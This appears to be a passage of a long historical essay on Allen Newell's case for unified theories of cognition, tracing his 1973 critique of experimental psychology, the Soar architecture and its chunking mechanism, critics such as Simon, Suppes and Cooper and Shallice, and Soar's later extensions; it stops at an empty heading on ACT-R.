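# Allen Newell's case for unified theories of cognition and the Soar architecture, 1973 to 1990, and what became of it

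## Newell's 1973 argument that psychology's experiments would not add up

A unified theory of cognition is a single set of mechanisms meant to explain the whole range of human cognition, including perception, action, memory, learning and language. Allen Newell (1927–1992), an American computer scientist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, made the best-known case for building one. In 1973 he complained that experimental psychologists were doing excellent work that would never amount to a theory of the mind. He proposed a remedy in his William James Lectures at Harvard in 1987 and in the book based on them, *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), using the computer program Soar as his example. Soar is a cognitive architecture, which is a proposal about the fixed memories and processes within which all of a mind's knowledge and skills operate. Over those years Newell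 made forecasts and experimentally testable claims about the mind, and gave his field advice. They are best judged separately, because a forecast can fail even when the advice that came with it was good.

Newell studied physics at Stanford, spent a year on graduate mathematics at Princeton and then joined the RAND Corporation, where he watched Air Force crews handle information at radar screens. *Allen Newell* (1997), a memoir by his collaborator Herbert Simon for the National Academy of Sciences, dates Newell's turn to studying the mind to a seminar in September 1954, where Oliver Selfridge described a running program that learned to recognize letters. With Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw, Newell wrote the Logic Theorist, which was finding proofs in symbolic logic by the summer of 1956. They then wrote the General Problem Solver, which compared the current situation with the goal, picked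 out a difference, and applied an operator that experience had linked to reducing that kind of difference. By 1972 Newell had been a professor in Pittsburgh for eleven years, and he and Simon had just published their long book on human problem solving.

Programs like these are information-processing theories of the mind. They describe thinking as a sequence of elementary operations on symbols held in memories, without describing neurons. In *Human Problem Solving: The State of the Theory in 1970*, Simon and Newell likened the psychologist to a spectator who wants to know how the magician got the rabbit out of the hat. A good theory predicts the performance and explains which processes produce it and which mechanisms carry out those processes. A program is a strict way to state such a theory because it has to do the task itself. To check the programs against people, Newell and his colleagues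 asked subjects to think aloud while they worked.

### The case against twenty questions

Newell first raised his complaint as a discussant at the eighth annual Carnegie Symposium on Cognition, held in Pittsburgh on May 19, 1972. His typescript is dated May 1973, and the proceedings, *Visual information processing*, came out that year. Citations that date the paper to 1972 use the year of the meeting. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) did not fault the quality of the papers, and he called several of the speakers his favorite experimenters. He had considered opening by choosing one of them, estimating how many more papers of this standard that person would write before retiring, and asking where psychology would be if it already had all those papers.

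Newell's argument begins with how experimenters choose their experiments. They discover a phenomenon and then run many studies on what affects it. In a few minutes, Newell listed 59 such phenomena, including only those on which he knew of at least two studies. They range from the mental rotation of shapes to the way chess masters perceive a board. To explain what they find, experimenters mostly pose either/or questions, and he listed 24: nature or nurture, serial or parallel processing, one memory store or two, and so on. Broader ideas, such as the idea that people process information, were too remote from laboratory work to determine which experiment to run next.

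The title refers to the parlor game in which a player identifies an object by asking yes-or-no questions. Twenty answers are enough to pick one object out of about a million, but only if each question stays settled, and Newell thought that in psychology they never did. His example was a paper by Wingfield and Byrnes that had just appeared in *Science*. It addressed a known finding that when people hear three items in the left ear and, at the same moments, three in the right, they find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report them pair by pair. Donald Broadbent had explained this by the time it takes to switch between ears, and hundreds of papers followed. Wingfield and Byrnes proposed that what mattered was how long each item decayed in memory, not how the items were grouped. Newell declined to judge whether they were right, but he was confident that they would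 not end the argument.

This is weak evidence for so large a claim. Newell said he was drawing a caricature, and he did not examine how each of the 24 oppositions had fared. The paper's main argument is his explanation of why such questions would stay open, which is much stronger.

People can do the same task in radically different ways. To predict what a subject will do, Newell wrote, an investigator needs to know the subject's goals, the structure of the task and the fixed structure of the subject's mental machinery. From these the investigator can work out which methods are available, and from the method predict the behavior. Without knowing the method, the investigator can predict very little, and a critic can always reopen a finding by thinking of a method that nobody had considered. Newell therefore told experimenters first to know the method the subject is using, and second never to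 average over methods.

Learning curves are the classic example of how averaging can hide the way individuals learn. Suppose ten people each grasp a rule all at once, one on the first trial, another on the second, and so on to the tenth. The group's average rises steadily by ten percentage points a trial, although nobody learned gradually.

David Klahr's symposium paper supplied a real case. Klahr was studying subitizing, the rapid judgment of how many items are in a small collection. He initially found that each extra item added 66 milliseconds to the response. When he excluded trials on which people moved their eyes, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds. Going from one item to four therefore adds about 200 milliseconds on the first figure and 75 on the second, a large discrepancy for anyone trying to identify the mental operation involved. However, the后 sample came from a single subject,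 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of eye movements. Newell welcomed the separation of the trials but asked whether anyone could assume that no further separation was needed. Even the remaining data required an assumption about the subject's method. Klahr explained one slightly low point by supposing that the subject knew there were never more than five items and so stopped early.

Newell also criticized how psychologists combined results. They kept only a one-line summary of each experiment, usually which side of an opposition it favored, and this made it easy to attack one result in isolation. He wanted to require anyone challenging part of a pattern of findings to show that the challenge fitted a substantial share of the whole pattern.

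### Control structure and productions

Newell thought the symposium papers lacked a model of the control structure, the part of a system that decides which basic operation is carried out next. He explained it with Fortran, the standard scientific programming language of the day. A reader can learn almost nothing about what a program will do from a list of Fortran's primitive operations, such as addition, sines, logarithms and assigning a value to a variable. That also depends on the order of the statements, the rules for evaluating algebraic expressions, the DO statement that repeats a block of instructions, and the branches that determine which statement runs next based on the data. Without knowing these, nobody can tell which sequences of operations are possible, let alone which are possible within given limits of time and memory.

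Newell's main example of the gap was Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's 1968 memory model, which he admired. They specified the memory stores and fitted data from several tasks with numerical precision. But they left control unspecified, so they had to concoct a separate model for each task. As long as theorists could do that, Newell thought, they could keep proposing new accounts of how people did any given task without having to abandon any.

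The only model of human control Newell knew of was the production system, a program made of rules called productions, each of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". A rule can act when its conditions match the contents of memory, and its action changes memory and so changes which rules match next. Schunn and Klahr, in *Stances: Production systems*, use the example of someone who shouts "fire" while you are reading. You stop and look around, though you had not been waiting for the shout. A conventional program would need an instruction to check for fire after every step of the reading. A production system can include one rule about fire alongside the rules for reading, and that rule can apply whenever its condition is met.

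Newell had run into the control problem in his own work. Simon recalls that the General Problem Solver tended to go deep into nested subgoals, and the top levels of the program had no way to regain control. Production systems, which programmers had introduced in the 1960s to help write compilers, offered a solution. By 1972 Newell had also tied them to a theory of the structure of memory, which made them a candidate theory of the mind as well as a programming technique.

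Experiments could test this part of the 1973 paper. Newell compared the problem to working out a computer's machine language from the output of running programs, without seeing any code. Almost any control scheme can carry out almost any method, so one task will not show which scheme is right. But schemes differ in how they encode information, how long each step takes and how much they must hold in memory, so a large and varied enough set of tasks should identify the right one. Newell supported production systems only tentatively and expected other proposals of their kind to follow.

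### Three remedies

Newell proposed three courses of action that could be combined. One was to build complete processing models, programs that carry out the experimental task from start to finish. The speakers' flow diagrams fell short because nobody could run them. William Chase and Simon came closest with their work on how chess players remember positions, especially once Simon and Kevin Gilmartin had turned it into a simulation. Even this work lacked a psychologically serious account of control.

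Newell also proposed taking a single complex task and explaining all of it. He suggested chess, though any task would do if it forced the separate studies to fit together. He admitted that he knew of no successful example, but he liked Donald Dansereau's thesis on mental multiplication, which covered problems such as 17 × 638. Dansereau's simulation had half a dozen or more parameters, such as the time needed to move a number between memories. He measured them in separate small experiments and put the results into the model, rather than adjusting them until the simulation matched people's times. Comparing the simulation's times with people's therefore tested whether the parts added up to the whole.

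Newell's last remedy was to keep psychology's many small experiments but build one program to perform them all. The program would have to take in the instructions for each task as well as carry it out. Otherwise the programmer would supply a new method each time, and Atkinson and Shiffrin's problem would recur. He suggested a standard intelligence test as an alternative target.

This remedy became Soar, though not directly. Newell had begun an earlier attempt at a broad system, MERLIN, around 1967, but it ran into such difficulties that he considered it a failure. From 1974 he worked with two former students, Stuart Card and Thomas Moran, on how people use computers. According to Simon, modeling whole tasks in that project pushed the group to think in terms of one broad theory. Planning for Soar began in the later 1970s. Soar is a production system with a single learning mechanism and a general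 way of handling situations in which its knowledge does not determine what to do next.

### What can be scored

Newell put his main forecast as a question: if psychologists carried on as they were for another thirty years, to about 2003, adding about a hundred phenomena and forty oppositions, would psychology then be a mature science? He could not convince himself that it would, even given another 300 papers as good as those he had just heard. The forecast is conditional, so it can be tested only if psychologists did carry on as before. It also gives no clear way to tell whether psychology has matured, because Newell's only criterion was that a mature science encompasses its subject, human behavior. He hoped the list of phenomena would double within ten years, so he was not forecasting an end to experimental discoveries.

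In the paper, Newell, who was born in 1927, gave 1992 as his supposed retirement date. He died on July 19 of that year. He wrote in closing that perhaps everyone should just keep playing the game, and by 1992 "we will have homed in to the essential structure of the mind." He attributed this thought to the contented half of himself, after giving the rest of the paper to the distressed half. It is better read as a half-ironic hope than as a prediction.

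Newell was more confident about artificial intelligence, where he saw "the ingredients of accumulation". In 1973 he judged that Terry Winograd's program for conversing in English about toy blocks was a real advance on earlier language programs, that robots were improving, and that newcomers kept producing programs that did everything earlier ones had done and more. He implied that this pattern would last. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, described the pattern more exactly. Researchers take up one task after another, crudely at first, and then refine their work. Game-playing, theorem-proving and medical diagnosis each form a separate strand. Progress within each strand is a kind of accumulation, but it falls short of the integration he was demanding of psychologists.

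### Simon's disagreement

Simon answered six years after the symposium, in "How to Win at Twenty Questions with Nature", the closing chapter of Cole's *Perception and Production of Fluent Speech* (1980). Newell also has a chapter in the book, on production systems and a speech-recognition program. Simon argued that the game could be won and that other chapters in the book showed this. One of his examples was work by Saul Sternberg and colleagues on the timing of rapid movements in speech and typing. He was defending the kind of sustained experimental programs that Newell feared would not add up.

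He set out the broader view in a 1991 keynote address, published as *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (Simon, 1992). He said psychology was already as cumulative as any other science. Theorists still tested their models on data that Hermann Ebbinghaus had collected in the nineteenth century. He set models "of middle range" alongside unified systems such as Soar. Each of these models covered one kind of activity, such as learning word lists or understanding physics problems. He recommended dividing the mind into levels and parts, explaining each, and building bridges between them. He described physics, the usual example of a unified science, as hundreds of pages of theory about particular phenomena, connected rather shakily to a few general theories.

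One of his examples shows results from separate experiments adding up without any unified architecture. People can hold material in short-term memory for about two seconds unless they rehearse it. Retrieving a familiar word or phrase takes about 300 milliseconds, and pronouncing it takes about 80 milliseconds per syllable. If *C* is the number of familiar units and *S* the number of syllables in the longest list a person can retain, then

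2,000 = 300*C* + 80*S*.

This gives a span of about five for one-syllable words and a little under four for three-syllable words. The numbers come from independent measurements, a virtue Newell admired in Dansereau's thesis. The result also assumes that the subject's method is rehearsal.

Newell and Simon agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Simon, too, thought that theories should be running programs, that different people use different strategies on the same task, and that averaging over subjects destroys the order of events a theorist most needs to explain. He also credited computer models with making accumulation much easier, which partly concedes Newell's case for complete processing models. They disagreed about whether those models need a common framework. Simon thought the parts of the mind were separate enough to study one at a time, but Newell thought that without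 a shared control structure every modeler would invent one without saying so, and nobody would notice when two models were incompatible. Simon suggested "unified theories of the control of cognition" as a better name for what Newell and others were building. He thought their goal was to show how one control structure could handle every cognitive process, and that nobody was building a single system to represent the "whole man". That goal is close to what Newell had found missing in 1973, though narrower than the theory he later wanted.

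Simon was warmer in his 1997 memoir, crediting Newell with increasing interest in theories of wide scope and permanently influencing cognitive science, though he thought it risky to guess how closely the eventual theory would resemble Soar. He wrote that their close collaboration had ended around 1972 without a rift, because they had different expectations about which research would be most productive. They continued to talk at least weekly until a few days before Newell died.

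## How Soar works and what the 1990 book claimed for it

Soar began as a teaching aid. In the fall of 1981 Newell wanted a program that students in Carnegie Mellon's introductory AI course could use to build problem spaces. A problem space is a set of states and the operators that turn one state into another. Solving a problem means searching the space for a path to the goal. Newell had no time to write the program alone, so he recruited John Laird, then a graduate student. Nobody put it to serious use, but according to Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, it contributed to a more ambitious project on weak methods, which are general ways of searching that need little knowledge of the task, such as always taking the step that looks best. Newell and Laird wanted a program that never had to select a method, because its knowledge of the task would lead it to behave as the appropriate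 method would. They wrote it in a production-system language from Paul Rosenbloom's work with Newell and named it Soar after its basic step, applying an operator to a state to get a result. In the summer of 1983 the three of them decided to commit their research to it.

### Memory, decisions and impasses

In the 1980s Soar had a single permanent memory, made up entirely of productions, and a temporary working memory for the current goals, the state of the problem and new input from outside. Its productions worked more like recollections than like steps in solving a problem. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, describe a production's conditions as the access path to a piece of stored knowledge and its action as the knowledge itself. All the productions that matched fired at the same time and added their knowledge to working memory. In most production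 systems, a production is a problem-solving step, and the system has to pick one when several match.

Soar makes its choices in a decision cycle. Productions fire, their results trigger further productions, and this continues until no more productions fire. Some of the results are preferences, which mark an operator as acceptable, unacceptable, or better than another. A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to select the next operator. Soar selects problem spaces and states in the same way.

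Often the preferences do not determine a choice. Options may tie, preferences may contradict each other, or every option may be ruled out. Sometimes nothing changes, for instance because no production carries out the operator Soar has selected. Each of these is an impasse, and Soar responds by setting up a subgoal to find the missing knowledge. It works on that subgoal in a separate problem space. If it reaches another impasse there, it sets up a further subgoal beneath the first.

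Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, explained the architecture with the eight-puzzle, a three-by-three frame that holds eight numbered tiles and one gap. Suppose the board and the goal are:

```
board:  1 2 _      goal:  1 2 3
        8 4 3             8 _ 4
        7 6 5             7 6 5
```

The only possible moves are sliding the 3 up and sliding the 2 to the right. Productions propose both moves, but none adds a preference for either, and the tie produces an impasse. Soar comes with 52 general-purpose productions for such situations, some of which suggest trying each move on a copy of the board and scoring the outcome. If a move scores +1 for putting a tile in its final place and −1 for taking one out of it, sliding the 3 scores +1 and sliding the 2 scores −1. Soar therefore adds a preference for sliding the 3, which breaks the tie and ends the subgoal.

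Chunking then stores the outcome. Soar works out which items in working memory the preference depended on, counting only those that were there before the impasse, and builds a production with those items as conditions and the preference as its action. In this case, when one available move puts a tile in its final place and another takes a tile out of its final place, the new production, or chunk, would create a preference for the first move over the second. The next time such a choice comes up, the chunk fires during the decision cycle and there is no impasse.

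The comparison did not involve the positions of the other tiles, so the chunk also applies to boards that Soar has not encountered. But solving the eight-puzzle sometimes requires moving a correctly placed tile out of the way, and then the chunk favors the wrong move. *SOAR* (Murdock and Davies, 1997), a summary of the 1987 paper, lists recovery from overgeneral learning among the things Soar could not yet do, along with deliberate planning and taking on new tasks automatically.

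Looking one move ahead and taking the better outcome is a weak method called hill climbing. In Soar this behavior follows from the tie, the general-purpose productions and the rule for scoring a board, without a built-in hill-climbing routine. This partly answered Newell's 1973 complaint that theorists invented a new method for every task, although somebody still had to supply the scoring rule.

### The uniformity bet

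The 1987 paper ended with eleven hypotheses about general intelligence. Several of them together proposed that one kind of long-term memory, one source of goals (impasses) and one way of learning (chunking) would be enough. John Anderson's rival architecture of the time, Act*, had a separate permanent memory for facts, and its productions set up subgoals deliberately.

Uniformity is appealing because it leaves a theorist fewer parts to adjust when a model fails. Some early evidence also supported it. Newell and his colleagues had found that chunking alone could produce new combined operators, rules of thumb for guiding a search, learning from outside advice and even abstract plans. Earlier programs had needed a special-purpose mechanism for each. Chunking also worked on an industrial problem when they rebuilt part of R1, John McDermott's expert system for configuring computers. Their version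 started with general but slow knowledge of the task, and chunking compiled it into fast, specific rules.

Facts were hard for Soar to learn by chunking. Suppose someone tells Soar that a colleague's telephone extension is 4172. If Soar copies the number straight into its answer, the number becomes one of the chunk's conditions, and the chunk will fire only when somebody supplies the number again. Soar instead has to assemble 4172 from digits it can already recall, using the number it was given only as a guide. Newell and colleagues counted this in the theory's favor. It made their model of verbal learning reconstructive and more like EPAM, an older model by Edward Feigenbaum and Simon. But the method is roundabout, and Soar's developers eventually stopped relying on chunking alone. They added separate memories for facts and events, as well as reinforcement learning, as Laird's *Introduction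 to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes.

### Practice and the power law

Chunking came out of research on practice. In 1979 Newell agreed to write a paper on the subject for a symposium that Anderson was organizing, and recruited Rosenbloom to help. They found that improvement followed the same curve over a wide range of tasks. If *T* is the time a task takes on the *N*th attempt, then

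*T* = *B* · *N*^(−*a*),

where *B* is the time on the first attempt and *a* measures how fast the person improves. With *a* = 0.4, ten times as much practice cuts the time to about 40 percent, because 10^(−0.4) ≈ 0.4. Someone who needs 10 seconds at first will need about 4 seconds on the tenth attempt, 1.6 on the hundredth and 0.6 on the thousandth.

Newell and Rosenbloom explained the curve by supposing that people store patterns they have met and respond to each as a unit. Small patterns recur often, so storing them soon speeds up performance. Large patterns save more time but seldom recur, so improvement slows down. One of their test cases was a reaction-time task in which at least one of ten lamps lit up, giving 1,023 possible stimuli. If all the stimuli are about equally common, any particular pattern on two of the lamps turns up about once in four trials, but a pattern on all ten turns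 up once in 1,023. In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) ran a limited version of the theory on this task, measured its performance in production-system cycles, and got practice curves that followed a power law.

This shows that chunking can produce the law. It is weaker evidence that people learn by chunking, because Newell and Rosenbloom designed the mechanism to explain that curve. The usefulness of chunking in planning and in learning from advice is stronger evidence, because they had not designed it for those purposes.

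### Time scales and numerical predictions

In the 1990 book Newell sorted behavior by how long it takes. Neurons work in about a millisecond and small neural circuits in about ten. Cognitive behavior takes from about a tenth of a second, the time for the simplest deliberate act, to about ten seconds. Over minutes and hours behavior becomes rational, meaning that a person's goals and knowledge predict it fairly well without any account of the machinery. Bowdoin College's *Unified Theories of Cognition*, a set of course notes on the book, concludes from this that the machinery constrains behavior less over longer time spans. A theory of the architecture is therefore easiest to test on fast behavior.

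On this scale, firing a production in Soar takes on the order of 10 milliseconds and a decision cycle takes on the order of 100. Newell and colleagues applied these figures to a famous experiment by Saul Sternberg. A person sees a few letters, such as H, P and Z, then another letter, and says as quickly as possible whether that letter was in the set. Answers take about 400 milliseconds plus 40 for each letter in the set, or 520 for a set of three. The extra time per letter is the same whether the answer is yes or no. This is odd, because a search that stopped when it found the letter would go through only half the set on average.

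At 40 milliseconds a letter, Soar has no time to select an operator for each one. The whole comparison must fit within one decision cycle, with one to three productions firing per letter. A decision cycle continues until its productions add nothing new, which would explain why people seem to check every letter even after a match. Newell and his colleagues did not think this determined the exact program people use. The experiment does not decide between architectures either. Productions in Act* take about 100 milliseconds, so Anderson explained the same data by activation spreading through memory.

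The book's best-known number is the rate of learning. TECFA's *Soar (A. Newell et al.)*, a summary from an educational-technology unit in Geneva, gives it as an average of 0.5 chunks per second, the rate at which impasses arise. Newell and colleagues list the equivalent figure, one chunk every two seconds, with the size of short-term memory among the parameters they thought every cognitive scientist knew. In that list, a chunk means a unit of memorized material, not specifically a Soar production. Soar's rate therefore agrees with a rough estimate that psychologists already had and is not a new prediction.

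At half a chunk per second, a person awake for 16 hours would add about 29,000 productions a day, which implies a very large memory. In 1992 Bob Doorenbos built a Soar system that learned more than 10,000 productions without slowing down. A person learning half a chunk per second would add 10,000 in less than six hours.

### From the Harvard lectures to the book

Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom had designed Soar to work well, without trying to match human data. By the mid-1980s they could see that it had many of the properties a model of human thought would need. Laird and Rosenbloom write that these observations, "combined with the pressure of an invitation from Harvard", led Newell to present Soar as the basis for a unified theory. They admit that Soar was "in many ways a weak vessel" for the purpose. In 1987 it could do little with the outside world, and most of the psychological models were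 unfinished. Newell's students produced several of these models to meet the deadline for the Harvard lectures.

Newell's claim for Soar was modest. His book says of unified theories, "I do not say they are here. But they are within reach" (quoted in *Mind Matters*, Carnegie Mellon University's 1992 booklet for a symposium in his honor). Newell's *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (1992) calls Soar an exemplar, meant to show what such a theory would be like and that one was feasible. He wrote that Soar was not the only candidate and that cognitive science was not ready to settle on one.

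In another piece from 1992, Newell compared the field to the high jump, in which each new competitor must clear a certain height just to enter. A candidate theory had to meet a similar standard for coverage, meaning how much of human behavior it explained and how well. Newell credited Act* with setting that standard and thought that Soar also qualified, even though it had so far served largely as an example. He wanted a game of "Anything you can do, I can do", in which each theory would be applied to whatever its rivals did well.

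The book's coverage is broad. It starts with reactions that take less than a second and with typing from a written text, then covers memory and how skill grows with practice. Newell also used Soar to model people solving puzzles in which letters stand for digits, drawing conclusions from syllogisms, checking sentences against pictures and following instructions. The book's example of child development is the balance beam, in which children of different ages predict which side will drop when weights hang at various distances from the middle. Newell acknowledged that the treatments varied in depth and adequacy.

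Tony Simon's SC-Soar, a model of series completion, shows how closely Soar models of that period fit human data. In series completion, a person has to find the rule behind a series such as A, B, A, C, A, ? and continue it. Lewis, Huffman and colleagues (1990), in *Soar as a Unified Theory of Cognition*, report that SC-Soar solved 10 of the 15 series that Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky had used with people. The five it failed on were among the hardest. On the ten it solved, the number of decision cycles it needed to find the pattern corresponded closely to how difficult people had found each series. The model fit the order of difficulty reasonably well, but nobody had yet compared its learning with people's.

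The speed of reading constrained the theory further. People read 200 to 300 words a minute, which leaves 200 to 300 milliseconds per word, enough for two or three decision cycles. Lewis and colleagues concluded that Soar must handle each word with a single operator, and that chunks must already hold the knowledge of grammar, meaning and context that the operator needs. In a very small set of test sentences, about half the chunks the language model learned applied only to particular words, and most of the rest were also fairly specific, so fluent reading would require an enormous number of chunks.

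These models shared an architecture, but each had its own productions and its own name: NL-Soar for language, SC-Soar for series, and Browser-Soar for a programmer searching a help system. In 1973 Newell had asked for one program that could take the instructions for any experiment and perform it. The work on following instructions was a start toward this, but in 1990 researchers were still writing most of the knowledge for each task by hand.

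### Newell's advice to the field

Newell ended the book by advising psychologists to develop many unified theories and build a community of researchers around each. He said they should absorb existing small-scale theories instead of replacing them, and be willing to change a unified theory drastically before abandoning it. He also wanted shared collections of experimental results to serve as benchmarks, models that outsiders could easily use, and practical applications that would help support the work.

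The advice about communities came from experience. Newell and colleagues thought the largest open issue was that almost nobody had worked with a complete architecture. Act* had existed for years but was so difficult to use that no community of skilled users had formed.

### Objections and replies

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints commentaries alongside its main articles, published the précis of the book in 1992. The philosopher Patrick Suppes enjoyed the book but doubted that problem spaces explained much. In *Problem spaces, language and connectionism*, he compared them to set theory, which can describe almost any structure and therefore tells us little about a particular one. Saying that all of physics concerns particles would not advance physics until someone added specific constraints. He thought the mind might instead consist of many distinct modules, only a few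 of them problem spaces.

Suppes was right about problem spaces taken alone. Soar's firmer predictions come from other parts of the theory, such as the timing of the decision cycle, and the analysis of Sternberg's experiment hardly uses problem spaces. His other criticisms are harder to answer. He found the treatment of language very sketchy, given that psychologists had published perhaps 10,000 articles with data on how people acquire it. He noted that most of the human features Newell listed for Soar, such as pursuing goals and being distractible, belong equally to animals without language. He also objected that probability had no central place in Soar, although uncertainty affects perception, planning and learning. That criticism applies to the design itself, since Soar's preferences could rank one operator above another but could not express how likely either was to succeed.

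In his published response, Newell cited newer Soar work on language comprehension and a neural-network version called Neuro-Soar. This work extended Soar's coverage, as his high-jump comparison required, but did not give probability a larger role. *Artificial Intelligence* ran its own reviews the following year, including Daniel Dennett's *Review of Unified Theories of Cognition, by Allen Newell* (1993). Newell had died by then, and Rosenbloom and Laird wrote the reply, *On Unified Theories of Cognition* (1993).

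The most severe assessment came from two London psychologists, Cooper and Shallice (1995). In *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, they argue that Newell had not shown how to avoid the problems of psychology's grand theories of the 1930s. They also raise the problem of irrelevant specification. A program will not run until someone fills in every detail, including many that the theory leaves open, so a reader cannot tell which parts of the program are claims about the mind.

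Newell and colleagues had already offered an answer to this in 1989. They wrote that every part of a complete architecture is a claim, down to the individual production, which is supposed to correspond to something the person knows. They added that many of these claims were no doubt false, as in any scientific theory. But they also conceded that modelers often posit what a person knows at the start of a task, and that behavior is extremely sensitive to those assumptions. When a model fails, the modeler can therefore change the starting knowledge instead of the architecture, which makes the architecture hard to refute.

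Cooper and Shallice called Soar an impressive body of research but judged that it was poorly specified as a theory and did not hold up under empirical testing. They thought unified theories could succeed, but only with rigorous testing and much more attention to method than the Soar researchers had shown.

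## What became of Soar, and how ACT-R compares

Soar's builders treated the criticisms in the commentaries on Newell's book as problems to fix. *Overview of Soar as a Unified Theory of Cognition* (Rosenbloom, Lehman and Laird, 1993) listed the weaknesses the commentators had seen, along with any work begun on each since the book. (Jill Fain Lehman led the Carnegie Mellon group for a few years after Newell's death.) Language, skill, and the integration of planning with action had several entries each. There were no entries for uncertainty, which Suppes had complained about, or for consciousness or Soar's bias toward AI. Many of the entries were dissertations or workshop talks, so the list shows what people were working on more than what they had settled.

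The evidence on scale was firmer. Bob Doorenbos followed his system of 10,000 learned productions with a 1993 paper called "Matching 100,000 learned rules". At Newell's rate of one chunk every two seconds, a person would learn 100,000 chunks in about three and a half days of waking life. The worry had been that adding productions would make it slower to find the ones that match. Soar's matching program keeps a record of partial matches and updates only those that a change in working memory affects, so most productions require no work at any given moment. These results, which came from particular applications, show that a very large memory of productions can work, though other sets of learned productions might still slow Soar down.

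### Simulated pilots

In the 1990s the American military paid for a much larger test of Soar. In his memoir *In Search of Insight*, Rosenbloom (2025) recalls that Laird's group at the University of Michigan modeled the pilots of fixed-wing aircraft, while his own group in Los Angeles worked on helicopters and their commanders. Each pilot was a separate copy of Soar, and the copies exchanged messages much as real crews would.

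The fixed-wing system, TacAir-Soar, flew every American fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a training exercise that ran continuously for 48 hours. It made about 700 flights. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that the system could carry out most of the missions the US military flies in such aircraft, keep track of the situation around it, and accept new orders in flight.

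This was real progress, because in 1987 Soar could do little with the outside world. It also answered the complaint about integration better than another laboratory model would have, because a pilot has to plan, react and communicate at once. It counts for less as psychology, because the builders were aiming for behavior that looked believable, and a program can fly a convincing mission without using a human pilot's method. Newell had warned in 1973 that even people can do the same task by very different methods. Some of the builders still argued that the constraints they had designed into the system supported claims about how human pilots must reason.

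### Learning facts with productions

Learning facts remained awkward for Soar, because any fact it copied became a condition of the chunk meant to recall it. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989), in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, call this the data chunking problem and illustrate it with "gaf", a nonsense word from the first list in a memory experiment. Soar needs a production that recalls "gaf" when it is thinking about that list.

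As with the telephone number, Soar had to assemble the word from parts it could already recall, in this case the 26 letters. But it also needed a test for the right word, and comparing the result with the original would put the original back among the conditions of the new production. So Soar first learned a separate production that marked "gaf" as familiar. It then built words until it reached one that was familiar but it could not yet recall. This might occasionally be the wrong word, and Soar would have to try again.

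There are 17,576 three-letter strings, far too many to try blindly, so Soar was allowed one look at the original to decide which letter to try next. This did no harm because, when chunking traces what a result depended on, it ignores preferences that only rank the options.

Retrieving facts such as "Fido is a dog" raised a further difficulty because they are true everywhere, whereas "Gaf" belongs to a particular list. A production with no conditions would recall Fido constantly, along with every other fact stored this way. Soar instead learned a branching series of tests based on the spelling of objects' names, not on what the objects were. If Soar has stored Fred, a cat, and is then given Fido, it retrieves Fred, finds that the third letters differ, and learns to replace Fred with Fido when the third letter is *d*. Each new object can add a branch.

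Rosenbloom and colleagues admitted that all this put the problem solver through "a number of contortions", and that nobody starting afresh would be likely to design a memory for events this way. They still advised against rushing to add new mechanisms, because a new mechanism can disrupt the old ones and the number of possible interactions grows very fast. Adding one too early also stops researchers from finding out what the existing design implies. They wrote that if they had done this themselves, they would never have discovered that chunking forces Soar to reconstruct what it learns.

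### Separate memories

Rosenbloom now says that new memories have essentially replaced data chunking. He explains that Soar had to interrupt its other work to memorize something, when it needed to do both at once. After the military project, he looked for ways to extend Soar while keeping it simple and elegant, but found none. An attempt to model emotion produced only a partial model of frustration. He left cognitive architecture for a decade.

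Laird continued developing Soar by dropping the rule that it should have at most one module for each major capability. *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2008) describes the long-term memories, new kinds of learning, and non-symbolic representations he added.

Soar stores facts in semantic memory by a deliberate action, so it can now keep the extension 4172 without assembling it from digits. To retrieve a fact, it places a partial description in a buffer, an area of working memory connected to another module, and receives the best match.

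Episodic memory records changes in working memory automatically, without any such decision. Given a partial description, Soar retrieves the most recent episode that fits and can then move to the episode before or after it. In *Extending Cognitive Architecture with Episodic Memory*, Nuxoll and Laird argue that general intelligence needs such a memory, and they demonstrate abilities that are difficult to achieve without one.

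Reinforcement learning adds numeric preferences to Soar. Each one estimates how much reward an operator will lead to in the current situation, and Soar adjusts the estimate from experience. Suppose the estimate is 4, the operator brings a reward of 1, and the estimate for the next operator Soar chooses is 5. The reward and the next estimate add up to 6. If Soar moves the original estimate a tenth of the way from 4 to 6, it becomes 4.2. This partly answers Suppes, since Soar can learn that one choice usually leads to more reward than another, but it does not give Soar a general way of reasoning about probabilities.

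The last large addition was imagery. *Extending Cognitive Architectures with Mental Imagery* (2009) describes giving Soar exact spatial positions and picture-like images alongside its symbols. An example in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* uses nearly all the new parts. Soar is told to imagine the word WOW and turn it upside down. It looks up the meanings of the instructions in semantic memory, rotates the image and recognizes MOM. Asked when it last saw that person's sister, it finds the aunt in semantic memory and then searches episodic memory for its last meeting with her.

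### Did the uniformity bet fail?

The 1987 hypotheses proposed one kind of long-term memory and one way of learning, and Soar now has several of each. The developers gave up uniformity because it made useful agents hard to build, not because an experiment on people forced them to. But Soar's subgoals still come from impasses, chunking still turns the work done in those subgoals into productions, and Soar still plans without a planning module.

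One could also say that the theory grew as Newell thought theories should. He had advised psychologists to change a unified theory, even drastically, before abandoning it, and the 1989 paper accepted that an architecture must sometimes change. By that standard Laird was right to change Soar, because he waited until the old design had shown its limits, and what he added has worked.

Both readings are right, because one concerns a claim about the mind and the other concerns how to do research. But Soar's growth removed a feature that Newell and his colleagues had counted in its favor. Soar originally had to reconstruct a fact to learn it, as human memory seems to do, whereas it can now store facts directly. The growth also strengthens Cooper and Shallice's doubts about testing. If developers can respond to any failure by adding a module, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.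 Rosenbloom still pursues uniformity with his later architecture, Sigma, which is meant to produce a wide range of abilities from a few general mechanisms based on probability.

### How ACT-R works

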